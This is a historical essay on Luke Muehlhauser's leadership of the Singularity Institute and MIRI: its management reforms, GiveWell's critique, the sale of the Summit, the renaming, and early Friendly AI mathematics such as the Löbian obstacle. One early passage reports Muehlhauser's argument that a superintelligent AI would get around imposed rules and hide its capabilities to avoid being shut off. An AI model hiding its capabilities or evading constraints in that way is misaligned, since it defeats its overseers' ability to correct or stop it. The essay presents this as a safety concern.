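# Luke Muehlhauser as executive director of the Singularity Institute and MIRI, 2011–2015

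## What was the Singularity Institute, and how did Muehlhauser come to lead it?

Luke Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small San Francisco Bay Area charity concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, as an unpaid visiting fellow in April 2011 and ran it from that November until mid-2015. While he was in charge, the institute put its management in order, sold its annual conference, changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and narrowed its work to mathematical research on AI safety. Krakovna (2015) announced in *MIRI's New Executive Director* that Nate Soares was taking over and that Muehlhauser was moving to a research post at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had earlier declined to recommend the institute to donors.

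### Intelligence explosion and Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its original stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders wanted such a machine soon because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption within a few years, and the institute turned from hastening smarter-than-human AI to making it safe. By 2011 its mission was to ensure that creating such an intelligence "benefits society".

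The institute's mission rested on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human ability would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Whether it would happen, and how fast, is uncertain, but the institute took the hypothesis seriously enough to ask what goals the resulting machine would have.

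Muehlhauser explained the worry in an interview that MIRI (2011) published that September. If programmers told a very powerful AI to maximise pleasure, he said, it might convert most of the Earth into computing hardware, killing everyone, and then fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that repeat the most pleasant experience possible. The AI would be doing exactly what the programmers asked. He argued that rules like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots would not help for long, because a vastly more intelligent agent would find a way around any constraint it had a reason to evade. An off switch would not help for long either, because the AI would have a motive to hide how capable it was, and even if one team unplugged its machine, others would be only months or years behind.

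The institute's answer was Friendly AI, a self-improving AI whose goals stay stable and humane. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Muehlhauser and Helm, describes the proposal as giving the AI our own wants before it improves itself beyond our control. The paper is mostly about why this is hard. People cannot say precisely what they want, and their present wants are a poor guide. Muehlhauser gave the example that he wanted to eat salty food all day but wished he didn't. He thought an AI should instead act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, which he called value extrapolation. Nobody knew how to compute that, or whether two people's extrapolated values would agree.

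Once the AI has the right goals, it must also keep them. Standard decision theory describes an agent that chooses among actions in the world, but not one that can rewrite its own procedure for choosing, as a self-improving AI would do repeatedly. The AI's goals would also have to survive changes in its understanding of what the world is made of, and to concern the world itself instead of the reward signal it receives. Muehlhauser said the institute had produced no AI code because most of these problems were mathematical or philosophical. That explanation is reasonable, but the lack of code meant that after eleven years outsiders could judge the institute only by its writing.

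### The institute in early 2011

Much of the institute's work in its first decade had little to do with solving those problems. It launched a programming language, Flare, and cancelled it in 2003. Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004 to 2009, oversaw a move from Atlanta to the Bay Area and won the support of the investor Peter Thiel. He also started the Singularity Summit, a public conference on future technology that first met at Stanford in May 2006. Michael Vassar became president in February 2009. That month Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum on human rationality, and seeded it with several years of his own essays. He hoped to gather people who could think clearly about a subject as odd as Friendly AI.

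The Summit and the forum were the institute's visible successes. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at the Summit at about 1,000 and LessWrong's readership at over 100,000 unique visitors a month. Many participants in the visiting fellows programme, which brought promising people to the Bay Area for a few months from 2009, had found the institute through LessWrong. *SIAI an examination*, a LessWrong member's 2011 study of the institute's tax filings, found that the Summit had gone from a free event to one that made a surplus in 2010. The member had wrongly expected a money-losing operation with many small donors; Thiel and a handful of others supplied most of the revenue.

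The fullest picture of the institute just before Muehlhauser arrived comes from Holden Karnofsky's notes on a February 2011 interview, in which the GiveWell co-founder asked the institute's staff to list everything they were doing. Vassar was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts to sort out the research on confusing practical topics such as diet. Yudkowsky was turning his essays into two books on rationality. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic journals, and two other researchers were preparing work for a conference on general AI. The visiting fellows were modelling "friendliness" and thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. All this cost about $500,000 a year. Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from Thiel.

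A diet panel was a strange project for an AI safety institute. The staff defended it as a way to demonstrate their general competence, but they were not sure it would remain part of the institute. LessWrong readers who saw the notes were puzzled, and one wrote that the transcript had left them less hopeful about the organisation.

Karnofsky had written in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he doubted that the institute was a good place to send money. In the interview he told the staff that he saw few impressive achievements, and that the people best placed to judge their arguments mostly ignored them. He reasoned that if the team really had rare insight, it should be able to turn some of it into publications, patents or products. The staff agreed about publications but were wary of patents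 and products, because knowledge useful for building general AI might speed up the development of dangerous AI. They could point to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas, found none and become a donor.

Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the stakes were so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected that argument, and the staff said they did too. The remaining question was whether this particular team could do the work, and the staff more or less conceded that an outsider should wait and see. They also had no immediate plans for more money.

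### The theft

In November 2009 Amy Willey, then an intern, uncovered an embezzlement at the institute. In its filing for that year, the institute reported a theft of $118,803, nearly a fifth of the $631,794 in gross receipts that Willey later reported to Karnofsky for 2009.

In 2012, Muehlhauser wrote that the theft happened in 2010, which looks like a mistake. Timelines quotes the institute's statement that the theft was discovered in November 2009, and the loss appears in the 2009 accounts. The same statement blames a contractor, but another entry in the timeline blames two former employees.

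Willey joined the staff that December as chief compliance officer and became chief operating officer a few months later. According to a commenter on *SIAI an examination*, board members gained online access to the bank accounts and began reviewing transactions at their monthly meetings. Another commenter argued that the institute was offering the public a general method for thinking better, and that a small charity that loses over $100,000 to theft has very likely failed to think well.

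### From visiting fellow to researcher

Muehlhauser came from outside both AI and academia. He had studied psychology at university, but found that he learned faster on his own and left without a degree. He wrote a blog, *Common Sense Atheism*, and hosted a podcast, *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*, where he interviewed philosophers and scientists. He was interested in why people confidently believe false things, which led him to LessWrong around mid-2010, where he came across Good's argument. In *High impact interview 1*, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, that he had decided within a few months that he had to change his whole life. He quit his job and moved to Berkeley.

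By then he was well known on LessWrong. His articles, many of them summaries of scientific research for lay readers, had quickly earned him more than 10,000 points of "karma", the score users give one another by voting, which is how the institute noticed him. He still assumed he was not special enough for an unpaid fellowship, and Louie Helm, a former fellow, had to persuade him over Skype to apply.

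The institute hired only people who had already done a lot of volunteer work, and Muehlhauser did much of his between April and August 2011. He and Salamon organised a one-week rationality camp for over 20 people. He also taught at a longer camp, wrote an introductory website on the intelligence explosion and published dozens of articles. An appeal on LessWrong that summer asked donors to mention his name with their gifts so that the institute could employ him full-time. On 1 September the board hired him as a research fellow and Helm as director of development. The summer fundraiser had brought in $250,000, and Muehlhauser credited perhaps a quarter or a fifth of it to Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The institute now had eight full-time staff, including four research fellows, at a total cost of $368,000 a year.

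Muehlhauser's most consequential job as a volunteer was writing the institute's first strategic plan. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said he had spent more than a hundred hours on it, working with everyone in the organisation. According to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the board ratified the plan, and the institute published it on 26 August 2011 in an effort to be more transparent.

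The plan has three strategies: solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, attract people and money, and make the organisation work better. Under the third, the institute, then eleven years old, intended to adopt some ordinary charity practices: listing its board members on its website, writing a conflict-of-interest policy, publishing audited accounts and giving each employee a job description.

The plan's research goals were more modest than its first strategy suggests. If fundraising held steady, Yudkowsky would finish his rationality books and then return to Friendly AI, and the institute would invite four to eight more outside associates. The institute would need another $500,000 to hire two more full-time researchers, offer prizes, and run a summer programme aimed at students from the mathematics and computing olympiads.

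The institute did propose to narrow its work in one real way, by handing its rationality training to a separate organisation. Muehlhauser said that LessWrong had been an indispensable source of money and staff, but that outsiders found it confusing for one organisation to work on both human rationality and advanced AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, a reader asked why the institute didn't spin off the Summit as well. In August 2011 the institute still wanted to expand the Summit, possibly to Australia, but it sold the conference sixteen months later.

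### The appointment and the supporters' questions

The institute needed someone new to run it because Vassar was starting a personalised medicine company. He kept the title of president but gave up his salary, at his own suggestion. Muehlhauser was the favourite for the job, but he had no management experience and hesitated over the offer. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, that others had tried and failed, and that the institute had kept Muehlhauser on its payroll as something of a gamble, well before anyone knew he would become director.

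Hours after his appointment in November 2011, Muehlhauser invited LessWrong users to question him in public, and he answered a first batch on video in December. The questions reflected the worries of the institute's own sympathisers. One user asked whether so many staff changes were a sign of instability, and another asked how it would look to have a director who had recently been an intern. Muehlhauser replied that the institute put people where they could do most good and did not care about length of service. That answer may have satisfied the forum but was unlikely to impress a university. His lack of a degree came up again in January, when Danaylov interviewed him for a podcast (*Luke Muehlhauser*, 2012).

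The hardest question came from a user called quartz, who asked what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Muehlhauser first took this to be about academic journals, and replied that the institute was not trying to get tenure. He had recently changed his mind about journals. In March 2011, before he joined, he had urged the institute to publish in mainstream ones, arguing that donors would take it more seriously, it would look more credible, it would spend less time answering the same objections, and other researchers would understand the problems and might help. In April, having seen the institute from the inside, he wrote a second post with reasons not to. He argued that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts than read the journals, that much of the work on a journal article is polishing after the ideas are already on paper, that reviewers dislike anything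 that sounds weird, and that publication takes four months to two years.

His model was the Polymath Project of 2009, in which the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog and 27 people solved it in 37 days of open discussion. He said LessWrong users had made progress on decision theory in a similar way. The comparison is too generous to the institute, because Gowers began with a precisely stated problem, and he and several of the participants were mathematicians whose judgement the whole field trusted. The case for journals also rested on outside testing rather than tenure. In February the institute's staff had told Karnofsky that their push for academic publication showed they were willing to let outsiders test them. The lack of such tests was still among Karnofsky's complaints in May 2012, when he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*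 why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

Quartz had meant that he wanted to see, within 15 years, a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI comparable to the standard works on causality and computation. He did not think it would appear unless research of sufficient quality began soon. Muehlhauser agreed, but thought such a book should not explain how to build dangerous systems.

The textbook was still a long way off. When a user called XiXiDu asked what the institute would have Terence Tao, one of the world's best mathematicians, work on if he offered his time for free, Muehlhauser read out the list of open problems from his September interview, each a sentence long. He said the institute would like to explain them in full technical detail but lacked the researchers and the money. His own promotion had just reduced the number of research fellows from four to three. He guessed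 that the thinking was already done for 30 to 40 papers, and he appealed for people who could write them up.

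## How was the institute reorganised, and why did it sell its conference and change its name?

In May 2012, six months after taking over, Muehlhauser posted a long list on LessWrong of what had changed at the institute since the previous September. He was replying to Holden Karnofsky, who had just explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. According to the list, the institute had previously had no working donor database, hardly tracked what its projects cost, and ignored its accountant's recommendations, and its staff had kept no record of their work.

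By May 2012 all staff shared worklogs with Muehlhauser, and he shared his own with them and the board. He met each staff member regularly, kept spreadsheets of what the major projects cost and published monthly progress reports. The institute had a proper donor database and had consolidated its bank accounts, which three or four people now checked so that another theft would be noticed. Muehlhauser was still taking advice from consultants about bookkeeping and looking for someone to do it. He also counted about a dozen staff dinners as a reform, because many of the staff had barely known one another.

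Muehlhauser also changed how the institute did research. Remote collaborators put in 80% to 95% of the hours on the dozen papers he had in development, while he directed the work and wrote the final drafts. He expected the institute to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all its earlier years combined. One reader objected that universities give this sort of support only to people who have already made discoveries. Muehlhauser admitted that his papers mostly summarised and clarified other people's ideas, and that the institute would have to hire someone else to do original work on Friendly AI. Two candidates had turned him down in the previous three weeks, and he thought the state of the organisation was part of the reason.

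When Muehlhauser arrived in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate to the institute. To improve it, he read what experts recommended, asked people who cared about the mission and had already solved the problem, and followed their advice. When he phoned the institute's official advisors, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He said many of the reforms came straight out of *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. He claimed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

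Some of this work had begun before Muehlhauser took over. He credited Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, with building a "real" board, which met monthly from February 2010, and with starting monthly financial reports that December. She also tracked the Summit's expenses, looked for sponsors and helped cancel programmes that gave poor value.

### Money or competence?

Yudkowsky added a comment to the list saying that the improvements "would not and could not have happened" without more money than the institute had had in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He wrote that the donor database, the strategic plan, the worklogs, the dinners and having a few people watch the bank accounts had cost very little. The papers and the new website cost more, but less than some things the institute had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. He said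 that the institute, which taught rationality, had itself been missing "general rationality".

Yudkowsky replied that Muehlhauser had misread him. He said he had meant only that money kept the institute going until it found someone who could run it. After they talked, Muehlhauser reported that several of Yudkowsky's apparent blunders now looked harder to foresee.

Their positions are compatible, since money can buy time without making anyone more competent. Ignorance is also only part of the explanation. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky had read the *Dummies* book in 2000, when he was founding the institute. A commenter familiar with the visiting fellows programme recalled that staff had spent between 400 and 1,800 hours on earlier strategy documents and abandoned them all. In this account, people were too worn out by other problems to learn how to run a charity, and hoped that someone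 else would. Another commenter had once offered to help with the organisation directly, but was told that he was "too competent" and should go and start another business.

A reader who had watched several Wikimedia charities develop thought this was normal for a young non-profit. Another suggested that if the institute had ignored standard management advice, it might also be ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Bad bookkeeping is weak evidence about whether the institute was right about AI, but outsiders who cannot check its technical arguments have to rely on other evidence.

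### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky published his critique of the institute on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, after GiveWell had opened a programme that could consider any kind of charity and readers had repeatedly asked about the institute. He showed Muehlhauser a draft first. Muehlhauser answered that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour.

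He disagreed with the institute about AI itself. He thought that an AI built to be Friendly would probably lead to disaster, even if a hundred experts had checked the design. He thought it would be safer to build "tools" that, like Google Maps, work out an answer and display it without acting on it. He put the chance that the institute's idea of Friendliness would prove irrelevant or unimportant at over 90%.

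A LessWrong user reposted his objections to the organisation for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*. The first was that the institute had written an enormous amount without clearly answering his basic doubts, even though raising awareness of AI risk was one of its main goals. He also thought it lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters cited Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had heard both speak at the Summit and thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions.

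Karnofsky also repeated his 2011 complaint that the institute passed up chances to test itself, for example with a commercial product. Charities lack the feedback that businesses get from customers, so he liked to see them create their own. The strategic plan and monthly reports had made the institute more open, but its goals were either very basic ("design a new website") or very vague ("publish more papers").

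The objection most likely to upset LessWrong readers was that the institute's staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he argued that writing well about rationality does not show that someone is rational, just as good essays about basketball do not show that their author can play. He wanted to see major achievements, prizes or wealth as evidence. He thought that overconfidence was already doing harm by leading the institute to blame its critics' reasoning instead of re-examining its own, choose staff and advisers who shared its preconceptions, and put too much trust in untested theories.

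He also saw a gap between the institute's stated goal of developing Friendly AI and its daily work. Its core staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky was writing popular books. His final concern was the theft, which was large relative to the institute's small budget and which the institute had never satisfactorily explained in public.

Karnofsky liked the staff's sincerity and thought that Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, the development director, were an improvement, but the two were too new for him to judge, so he relied on the institute's record. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to give to a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable gifts until the donor recommends where to send them. He argued that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's own mission than giving it, because it would give the institute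 an incentive to improve.

### The replies

Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. The institute sent him fewer than 14,000, in Muehlhauser's list, his longer reply and an essay by Yudkowsky on tool AI. Yudkowsky argued that tools have hidden dangers too, and that deciding which design is safe takes the same experts the institute was trying to recruit. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams carefully built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

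Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, because it did not have the time and money to write them up. He said it lacked impressive endorsements because it had not tried very hard to get them, although the leading AI textbook now discussed its work. He also agreed that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and said this was one reason to set up a separate organisation to study and teach rationality.

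He disputed the criticisms about feedback and priorities. On feedback, he wrote that commercial inventions would distract the institute from its work and that forecasts about the next 30 years cannot be tested quickly. But he acknowledged that the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research group working on similar questions, had won outside recognition through peer-reviewed papers and awards, which somewhat weakens his argument. On priorities, he argued that a Friendly AI team needed a few million dollars a year and a supply of brilliant, altruistic mathematicians. The institute had had neither until recently, so it had built a movement first.

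Muehlhauser also questioned the donor-advised fund, since the charity that runs one can legally overrule the donor. He later looked into this and agreed with Karnofsky that the big providers were unlikely to do so. His better argument was that improvement costs money and is dull to fund, so withholding donations from the institute might prevent the reforms Karnofsky wanted.

Karnofsky was not persuaded. He thought Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were defending the institute by broadening its mission, which only raised the standard it had to meet. A donor can judge a group with one narrow research goal by that goal, but has to trust the people running a group that promises to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best. Muehlhauser had offered Yudkowsky's essays, the Harry Potter fan fiction and the Summit as evidence that the institute's people were good. Karnofsky had enjoyed all of them but did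 not think they were enough.

They also disagreed about which organisations to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser compared it with the few other groups working on AI risk, while Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for money. Muehlhauser's comparison makes sense for donors who have already decided that AI risk matters most, but Karnofsky's is the right one for everyone else. The management reforms could not settle the disagreement, because a well-run institute can still do research of little value.

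### Money and staff, 2011–2015

Supporters did not take Karnofsky's advice. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported that donors had given the full $150,000 sought in the summer appeal, which matching gifts doubled to $300,000. Contributions for the whole year rose by half. The table shows figures in thousands of dollars from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the institute's tax filings. "Pay" combines executive compensation with other salaries and wages.

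| Year | Revenue | Contributions | Programme income | Asset sales | Expenses | Pay | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 946 | 664 | 282 | 0 | 956 | 321 | 430 |
| 2012 | 1,634 | 1,006 | 295 | 332 | 1,314 | 428 | 752 |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 1,329 | 1 | 366 | 702 | 301 | 1,778 |
| 2014 | 1,128 | 1,238 | 7 | −129 | 948 | 438 | 2,186 |
| 2015 | 1,659 | 1,584 | 22 | 4 | 1,653 | 629 | 2,257 |

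In 2011 the institute spent slightly more than it received. Its spending almost halved in 2013, the first year without the Summit or the rationality training, while contributions reached twice their 2011 level. By the end of that year it had about two and a half years' expenses in reserve.

The institute had eight full-time staff in September 2011. According to a comment under Karnofsky's post, everyone except Yudkowsky earned between $42,000 and $48,000. Willey left at the end of 2012. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) linked her departure to a move to Michigan and the sale of the Summit, which she had organised. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky named Muehlhauser, Helm and Malo Bourgon as the three people handling administration and the research workshops. The pay bill doubled between 2013 and 2015. Muehlhauser earned $67,000 in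 2014 and Yudkowsky $103,120, according to ProPublica.

The 2011 strategic plan called for audited accounts, but the first audit covers 2016, after Muehlhauser had left. In 2012 a reader reported that an accounting student he knew would never donate to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser replied that no accountant would sign off on the books until a bookkeeper had cleaned them up, and that the institute needed donations to pay for this. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists an accountant's review, which is a lighter check than an audit, for each year from 2012 to 2015. The delay was not unusual by the standard Yudkowsky had given. He had said that charities normally start outside audits at about $2 million a year in donations, and the institute first passed that level in 2016.

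### Giving up the rationality training and the Summit

The institute had planned since 2011 to hand its rationality training to another organisation, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) took it over in 2012. Muehlhauser thought this would end the confusion over what the institute was for. He also thought that CFAR, which could sell things that served its own mission, would get the commercial feedback that Karnofsky wanted and the institute considered a distraction. The institute helped launch CFAR, partly with money from the summer appeal.

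The institute had not set out to sell the Summit. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that Singularity University made an offer, that the institute decided in mid-2012 to negotiate, and that it would have kept running the conference if the deal had failed. Kurzweil had co-founded Singularity University, a training organisation, to teach business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies. Only weeks before the institute decided to negotiate, Karnofsky had complained about the gap between its goals and its activities, which may have made the offer look more attractive.

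Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December. The purchase included the conference, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org, and the institute agreed to help produce some later Summits. The university planned to expand the event to cover the subjects it taught, including energy, medicine and entrepreneurship. Its chief executive, Rob Nail, expected the conference to enrich the university's teaching and extend its international network.

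The sale gave the institute money and time. Muehlhauser said the payment would help expand technical research, and that he wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and would not pay for daily operations. Muehlhauser wrote that after 12 years spent largely on movement-building, it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

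Neither announcement gives the price. ProPublica lists income from asset sales of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, but does not identify the assets. The same line is negative in 2014, so it must include something besides the Summit, and the first two figures cannot be assumed to add up to the price. The sale's effect on income is a little clearer, since the institute's programme income, presumably mostly from Summit tickets ($635 for two days in August 2012), fell from $295,086 to $1,203 in a year. That is income before costs, so the lost profit was smaller.

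Many supporters were glad that the institute gave up the conference. Joshua Fox's *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a history of the "Singularity" organisations by a long-standing supporter, says the Summit had always been off-topic, because speakers talked about whatever technology interested them and even the institute's representatives often strayed from the intelligence explosion. Fox thought the rationality work had recruited good people but distracted the institute from AI risk. He also thought recent changes had resolved many of his old complaints about how the institute was run. One commenter had found it bizarre that the institute gave a stage to people who disagreed with it, and now expected to donate more.

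### From Singularity Institute to MIRI

The institute needed a new name because it had sold its brand. People had confused it with Singularity University for years. Kurzweil used "singularity" for accelerating technological change in general, Yudkowsky used it for the intelligence explosion, and most people had only heard of Kurzweil. Someone from the institute complained on LessWrong that almost every journalist mixed up the two organisations. He had explained the sale to one man, who still thought he was from Singularity University and wrote to him suggesting a product now that the university had acquired the Summit.

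On 30 January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI said it had chosen the name after much discussion and some market research. Researchers had told it that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that an organisation's work can change. It therefore wanted a name as bland as the Santa Fe Institute or the Stanford AI Laboratory. "MIRI" was also easy to spell and pronounce.

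LessWrong users mostly approved, some because they had always found "Singularity" embarrassing. Fox liked "machine intelligence" because software companies had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" since the field's collapse in the early 1990s. He conceded that the name would suit any AI laboratory, including one rushing to build the kind of AI that worried MIRI. One reader doubted that the change was worth what the university had paid, and another remarked that the same people were still doing the same things. A third pointed out that "Miri" is also a *Star Trek* episode in which the heroes must persuade a planet of children that an existential threat is real, which someone at the institute said was a coincidence.

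The new website opened in March 2013 at intelligence.org, because miri.org was not available. According to MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org*, the design reflected the institute's move from movement-building to technical research by featuring its research and research advisors prominently on the home page. MIRI reported that the site averaged 28,613 visitors a month in its first year, about twice as many as the old one.

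The institute held its last Singularity Summit in San Francisco in October 2012. There was no Summit in 2013, and Singularity University had still not scheduled the next one when Muehlhauser reviewed that year at the start of 2014.

By then he had also qualified his view that the movement-building was done. He still thought that explaining AI risk directly to the public achieved little. But when he asked new donors and researchers how they had found the institute, the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, followed by Yudkowsky's essays. Muehlhauser acted on this evidence, though it was informal and came only from people he happened to notice. In 2013 MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters and kept Yudkowsky on salary while he took time off from its research to write new chapters, and Muehlhauser planned more of both for 2014.

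## Why did the institute turn to mathematics, and what did that produce?

In April 2013, a few months after selling the Summit and changing the institute's name, Muehlhauser announced that the institute would do less public outreach and concentrate its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The new strategy followed dozens of hours of planning since January and advice from more than 20 outsiders (MIRI 2013).

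Muehlhauser divided the institute's research into expository, strategic and Friendly AI work. Expository research explains what insiders know but have only discussed in conversation or on mailing lists. Strategic research covers how AI may develop and what anyone can usefully do about it now. Friendly AI research includes well-defined mathematical problems and philosophical problems that nobody can yet state precisely, such as what people would want if they knew more. Muehlhauser hoped that the philosophical problems would become mathematical, as the concept of information did when Claude Shannon defined it mathematically in 1948.

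### Muehlhauser's own writing

Muehlhauser himself was mostly an expository writer. He wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* with Anna Salamon, and it was among the papers the institute sent to dozens of interested people every month. He also wrote 15 of the 23 analysis posts that MIRI listed for 2013. The most popular, "When Will AI Be Created?", had about 15,500 page views.

In the second half of 2013 the institute also published 16 interviews with experts on subjects from computer security to biotechnology. An interview took a few hours of staff time, while an in-depth post took 10 to 60 hours. Two interviews, with the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, drew about 13,500 views each. Muehlhauser planned at least four interviews a month for 2014.

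Muehlhauser wanted the interviews to test the institute's assumptions as well as to make contacts, but they worked better for making contacts. He admitted that the year's research had changed the institute's views only slightly, and guessed that it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to shift the odds on one important strategic question by a factor of two.

### The case for mathematics

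Muehlhauser wanted to leave public outreach to Oxford and Cambridge. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was already talking to the public about AI risk, and Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was starting to. Muehlhauser's institute could not match their prestige. Writing more basic explanations also seemed unnecessary, because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was finishing a book on the subject, *Superintelligence*.

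Muehlhauser thought good strategic research was valuable but hard to buy. Few people knew enough to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because insiders had not written down most of their analysis. Carl Shulman would spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, but strategy would take up less than half of the research budget.

Muehlhauser thought the institute had a comparative advantage in mathematics because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky probably had, but few others had tried, so this is weak evidence of the work's quality.

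Muehlhauser's most interesting argument was that a mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without sharing the institute's worries. Strategic arguments about AI, by contrast, depend on several disputed assumptions that the reader must accept first. Tim Gowers read and commented on a draft of the institute's first new result within hours after it was posted. Muehlhauser had taken Gowers's Polymath Project as a model in 2011.

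Yudkowsky supported the change for somewhat different reasons, which he explained in October 2013 when he and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers. In the transcript (MIRI 2014), he says that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the institute should "just go do it". He had little hope of handing useful results to a careless AI project at the last minute, because he thought the builders would have to design for safety from the start.

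Muehlhauser agreed that someone had to begin, but he was less sure how AI would develop, and many of his reasons for starting were indirect. He expected to learn some strategic facts, such as how much harder a Friendly AI is to build than any other kind, only by trying to build one. He also thought that technical problems attracted cleverer people, some of whom then turned to strategy. His example was Paul Christiano, a Berkeley graduate student who was drawn by a puzzle about confining an AI with cryptography and then spent over 200 hours discussing strategy with Shulman.

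Muehlhauser doubted that the institute would build most of a Friendly AI itself, so he could defend the mathematics even if it was never built into an AI. This makes his case stronger than Yudkowsky's, but also harder to test.

### The Löbian obstacle

One of the first problems that the institute wrote up for outsiders concerns an AI that improves itself by building a successor. Suppose the AI acts only after proving, in a formal mathematical system T, that the action is safe. It is considering building a more capable successor that would follow the same rule and also use T. The AI cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because if it could predict them all, the successor would hardly be cleverer, so it needs a general guarantee that those actions will be safe.

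By studying the design, the AI can establish that the successor will act only when T contains a proof that the action is safe. To conclude that the action really will be safe, it must also accept that whatever T proves is true. It cannot do that, because of a theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb. Write φ for any statement and □φ for "T contains a proof of φ". For any T strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic, Löb's theorem is:

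If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only when it already proves φ. If it could prove this about every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ":

1. Suppose T proves L. T can then also prove that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give φ. So if T proves L, it proves φ, and T can carry out this argument itself.
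2. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 1, this gives "if T proves L, then φ".
3. That sentence is L, so T has proved L.
4. By step 1, T proves φ.

The cautious AI therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. It can approve one that uses a weaker formal system, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But then each generation would have weaker mathematics than the last, and the line of successors would eventually end. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver, who visited one of the institute's workshops, described the same difficulty for a machine that rewrites its own code. Such a machine cannot verify even the reasoning it uses before the change.

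Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a Google engineer, found two technical ways around the obstacle in their 2013 paper on "tiling agents", agents that build others like themselves. Each allows an endless chain of agents in which every agent can justify building the next and none falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength. Neither is a plausible design for an AI. In one, the agents can end up believing that standard set theory is contradictory. In the other, their reasoning depends on an unknown number with no clear meaning for a real agent.

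### A logic that describes its own probabilities

At the institute's first research workshop, in November 2012, Christiano suggested the more natural idea of replacing truth with probability. He, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, also of Google, then spent a week proving that one version after another would not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that seemed to work.

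Their result gets round a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Tarski showed that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then also express "this sentence is not true". According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), such a language can still contain a function P that stands for the probabilities it gives its own sentences. The probabilities obey a reflection principle, for any sentence φ and any rational numbers a and b:

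If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

If a reasoner using this logic assigns φ a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that the probability lies in that range. It can know its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly.

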